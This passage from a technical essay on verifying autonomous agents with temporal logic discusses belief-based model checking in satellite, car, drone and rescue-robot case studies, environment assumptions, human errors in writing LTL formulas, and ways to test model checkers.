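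Dennis and colleagues build this limit into the formula. They check □**B**¬*bad*, where **B** means "the agent believes", instead of □¬*bad*, "nothing bad ever happens". They argue that the most important thing to verify about a decision-maker is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. Their paraphrase of the formula, that the agent never believes something bad happens, is slightly weaker, because an agent with no opinion about *bad* fits the paraphrase but violates the formula. With three truth values, the formula means G *bad*=0 and the paraphrase means G ¬(*bad*=1).

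The researchers' main case study is a group of satellites flying in formation in low Earth orbit, where each pass over a ground station allows only 5 to 15 minutes of contact. Each satellite has thrusters along three axes, *x*, *y* and *z*. Each thruster has two fuel lines, and the satellite's agent switches lines if one breaks. A separate program turns measurements, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into beliefs, such as "thruster *x* is broken". The researchers read this program to find which beliefs the agent could receive, then had AJPF try the possible combinations of selected beliefs each time the agent acted.

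| What the agent eventually believes | Assumptions | Possible faults | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it is holding its position | it gets a plan, and the plan works | none | 33 | 10 s |
| it is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | planning succeeds | *x*, *y*, *z* | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| it is holding its position | it gets a plan, and the plan works; changing lines repairs a fault; no fault leads to an abort | *x* only | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

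The last check leaves out faults in *y* and *z* because the assumptions about them would have made the automaton too large to build in reasonable time. The second check handled only about 3.5 states per second because it ran real code.

The programmers had already tested the agent in simulation, where another program inserted hardware faults, and on physical satellite models. Model checking exposed cases they had missed. For example, a thruster could report a new fault after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre, or break again after a successful repair. The researchers added plans for these cases. In the check, however, they let beliefs change only when the agent acted, as if reasoning took no time, so it does not cover a thruster that fails while the agent is deliberating.

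In another case study, Dennis and colleagues proved that a car's agent accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. They took the definition of a safe distance from other researchers, who had proved that it prevents collisions. The car may accelerate at rate *A* for the reaction time ε before it brakes at rate *b*, so at speed *v* the safe distance has to include the term (*A*/*b* + 1) · ε · *v*. The condition printed in the paper lacks this term. At 30 metres per second, with *A* = 2, *b* = 4 and a reaction time of one second, the missing term is 45 metres. If the car's software had the same omission, the agent would believe its distance was safe when it was much too close, and the proof about the agent would still succeed.

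An engineer can make the propositions match the facts more closely by including more of the software in the model. Dinh and Holvoet do this for a pylon-inspection drone in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*. Their model represents the battery level as a number, which a small automaton classifies as ok, low or critical using two thresholds. This excludes the impossible combinations that arise when each threshold is a separate Boolean variable. But the model still assumes that the output of the perception software is correct. The drone counts an inspection point as visited when the measured distance to it is zero, so if the position estimate is five metres off, it can count every point as visited without reaching any of them.

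The perception software therefore needs its own tests. Cardoso and colleagues recommend using several methods on each component, because tests can run on the real code, while formal verification usually works only on an abstraction of it. For their planetary rover, they list only testing for the vision component, but testing, simulation and formal methods for the agent that selects plans. They count one point for each method used on each of four components, which gives 9 out of 12, or a "confidence" of 75 per cent. This number measures the variety of checks and is not a probability. It also weights every component equally, although an error in the vision component could undermine everything the other checks established about the agent.

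### Assumptions instead of a model of the world

A detailed model of a robot's surroundings is hard to build and contains many hidden assumptions. Dennis and colleagues and Dinh and Holvoet therefore let the agent's inputs vary freely and state their assumptions as LTL formulas. The model checker then tests

*assumptions* → *property*

on every run. One of Dinh and Holvoet's assumptions is that the drone's altitude increases whenever it carries out the action "take off". The properties include that the drone flies only after an operator has started the mission, and that it eventually visits all three inspection points. The researchers derived the assumptions partly from their knowledge of the drone and partly from counterexamples, which showed them what the drone depends on.

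Dennis and colleagues show how such assumptions can turn a result about beliefs into one about the world. A rescue robot searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person:

1. Model checking shows that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes of each square that it is there.
2. Assume that the robot's beliefs about its own position are correct. It then really does visit all nine squares unless it believes at some point that it sees a person.
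3. Assume that the person stays in one square. The robot then either enters that square or believes it sees a person.
4. Assume that the robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square. In both cases, it has then found the person.

If the person can move, the third step fails, because the robot may always arrive at a square after the person has left.

When an assumption is false on a real run, the formula *assumptions* → *property* is true of that run whatever the agent does. A passed check still guarantees a safety property on such a run for as long as the environment can still meet all the assumptions. Suppose the drone flew without permission at step 10, and the take-off assumption failed only at step 1,000. If the environment could still have met all the assumptions after step 10, the model would contain a run that starts with the same ten steps and satisfies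 every assumption. That run would violate the formula, so the check would have failed. A passed check guarantees nothing about a liveness property such as visiting all three points, because the drone may not have reached them when the assumption fails.

The best protection is to monitor the assumptions while the agent runs. If the drone tries to take off and its altitude does not increase, a monitor can detect this at once and call the operator. An assumption such as "if the satellite's agent requests a plan, it eventually receives one" needs a deadline before it can be monitored this way, because without one the plan could still arrive after any finite log ends.

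Adding an assumption for each counterexample can also produce assumptions that contradict each other, in which case every property passes vacuously. An engineer can detect this by checking *assumptions* → *false*, which should fail.

An assumption can also hide the agent's own mistakes. One assumption in the satellite study is that a broken thruster never leads to an abort, but aborting is the agent's own action. An agent that aborted at the first fault would make the assumption false and so satisfy the formula. It would be safer to assume something about the hardware, for example that at most one fuel line of each thruster breaks.

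### Formulas that do not mean what their authors intended

The satellites get their positions from a leader, an agent that does not control a satellite itself. Dennis and colleagues also checked that this leader never believes it has assigned a satellite to two positions at once. In shortened notation, the printed formula is

G *left* → ¬(*middle* ∧ *right*)

This is true even if the leader assigns the satellite to both the left and the middle position, because the formula has "and" where it needs "or". The brackets are also wrong. G applies only to *left*, so the formula requires nothing unless the leader assigns the left position forever. The checked file may have been correct, but a reader of the paper cannot tell.

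Such slips are common even among people who know LTL. For *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) had 90 students write and answer questions about LTL, then gave the most revealing questions to three groups. When translating formulas into English, 57 other students got 23 per cent of their answers wrong, 29 researchers with some experience of LTL got 15 per cent wrong, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud got 24 per cent wrong. When translating English into formulas, the same groups got 47, 28 and 47 per cent wrong. These rates probably overstate everyday errors, because the study used questions chosen from those that tend to cause mistakes.

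The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. This would turn the stability pattern FG *b*=1 into F *b*=1, which only requires *b* to be true once. A few participants misread the FG pattern and thought the condition must stay true once it becomes true. In the synchronous run of the six-rule example, *b* becomes true, then false, and then true for good. FG *b*=1 holds on this run, but these participants would have said it does not.

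In five later surveys, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, included people who attended a research symposium on temporal logic. The first three groups in the table answered questions about a version of LTL for finite runs, and the embedded systems students about standard LTL. The figures are percentages of wrong answers:

| Group | Writing a formula | Describing a formula | Deciding whether a run satisfies a formula |
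|---|---|---|---|
| students of self-programming agents, 2023 | 21.1 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| students of self-programming agents, 2024 | 25.0 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| symposium attendees and colleagues | 33.7 | 19.8 | 8.3 |
| embedded systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 66.1 | 48.4 | 27.2 |
| embedded systems students, after the lecture | 63.3 | 39.2 | 19.9 |

The questions differed between surveys, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But in every group, judging a single run was much easier than writing a formula.

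Judging all possible runs is much harder. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to assess specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid, written in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities and time intervals. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met a specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average (standard deviation 20 percentage points), while guessing would give 33 per cent. Presenting the formula as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

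Participants tended to approve specifications, and when a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more than half the time. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, which would mean they answered an E question instead of an A question. The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored better on average but were just as confident when they were wrong.

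Most participants were new to temporal logic, and engineers would normally give the task to a model checker. The study therefore shows more about the limits of reviewing specifications by eye than about how well people understand single formulas. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) later tried to improve performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. Accuracy averaged 65 per cent and did not differ significantly between participants with and without active learning.

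Machine translation has similar problems. Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations on one benchmark had the right meaning. The target language was PDDL, which describes planning problems, so the figures do not apply directly to LTL. In *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translation into PDDL, 94.4 per cent of GPT-4o's descriptions looked valid but only 24.8 per cent were correct. GPT-4o is an old model, so current models may do much better. The gap between the two numbers matters more because it shows that correct syntax is poor evidence of correct meaning.

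Since people judge single runs well, a tool can ask them about runs instead of formulas. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a program that keeps a list of candidate formulas, finds a run on which two of them disagree, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate. For a robot that picks up and delivers objects, two of the candidates are:

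- G (*pickup* → F X *deliver*)
- G (*pickup* → X (¬*pickup* U *deliver*))

The run "pick up, pick up, deliver" satisfies only the first formula. A user who wants the robot to deliver each object before picking up the next rejects this run, which rules out the first formula without the user having to read either one.

The program identified all 36 target formulas in the test when it compared every remaining candidate, and needed fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial examples. However, a simulated user answered the questions and judged every run correctly. A real user might misjudge a run, which could eliminate the correct formula. The program also works with finite runs, so its questions cannot cover reasoning that never settles.

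### Errors in the checker

When a check fails, an engineer can replay the counterexample to confirm the fault, but a passed check gives the engineer nothing to replay, so an error in the checker can go unnoticed. Zamponi and colleagues, for example, found such an error in an earlier consistency checker.

A checker may also search only part of the model. If a variable such as distance can take infinitely many values, nuXmv uses methods based on bounded model checking, which looks for counterexamples up to a certain length. Dinh and Holvoet warn that it can miss longer ones. For example, if a 30-variable binary counter triggers a clash only at its last value, a search of the first 1,000 steps misses the clash. An engineer can make the search complete by rounding distances to a limited range of whole numbers, but then has to show that the rounding does not hide a fault.

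One way to test a checker is to plant a fault in the agent it checks. Without the rule *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d*, the six-rule example loops under synchronous semantics, so a checker that still reports it as stable is wrong or has the wrong settings. Passing this test does not prove that the checker is free of errors.

For stronger evidence, the checker can produce a certificate that a much simpler program can verify. To certify stability, the checker numbers each reachable state, giving 0 to the settled valuations, so that every step from any other state leads to a state with a smaller number. In the six-rule example, the states from 1??? to 0100 get the numbers 6 to 0. To certify that rules never clash, the checker provides a set of states that includes every initial state and no state with a clash, and every step from a state in the set leads to another state in the set. If the model is small enough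 to list, the simpler program can confirm either certificate by applying the rules once in each state.
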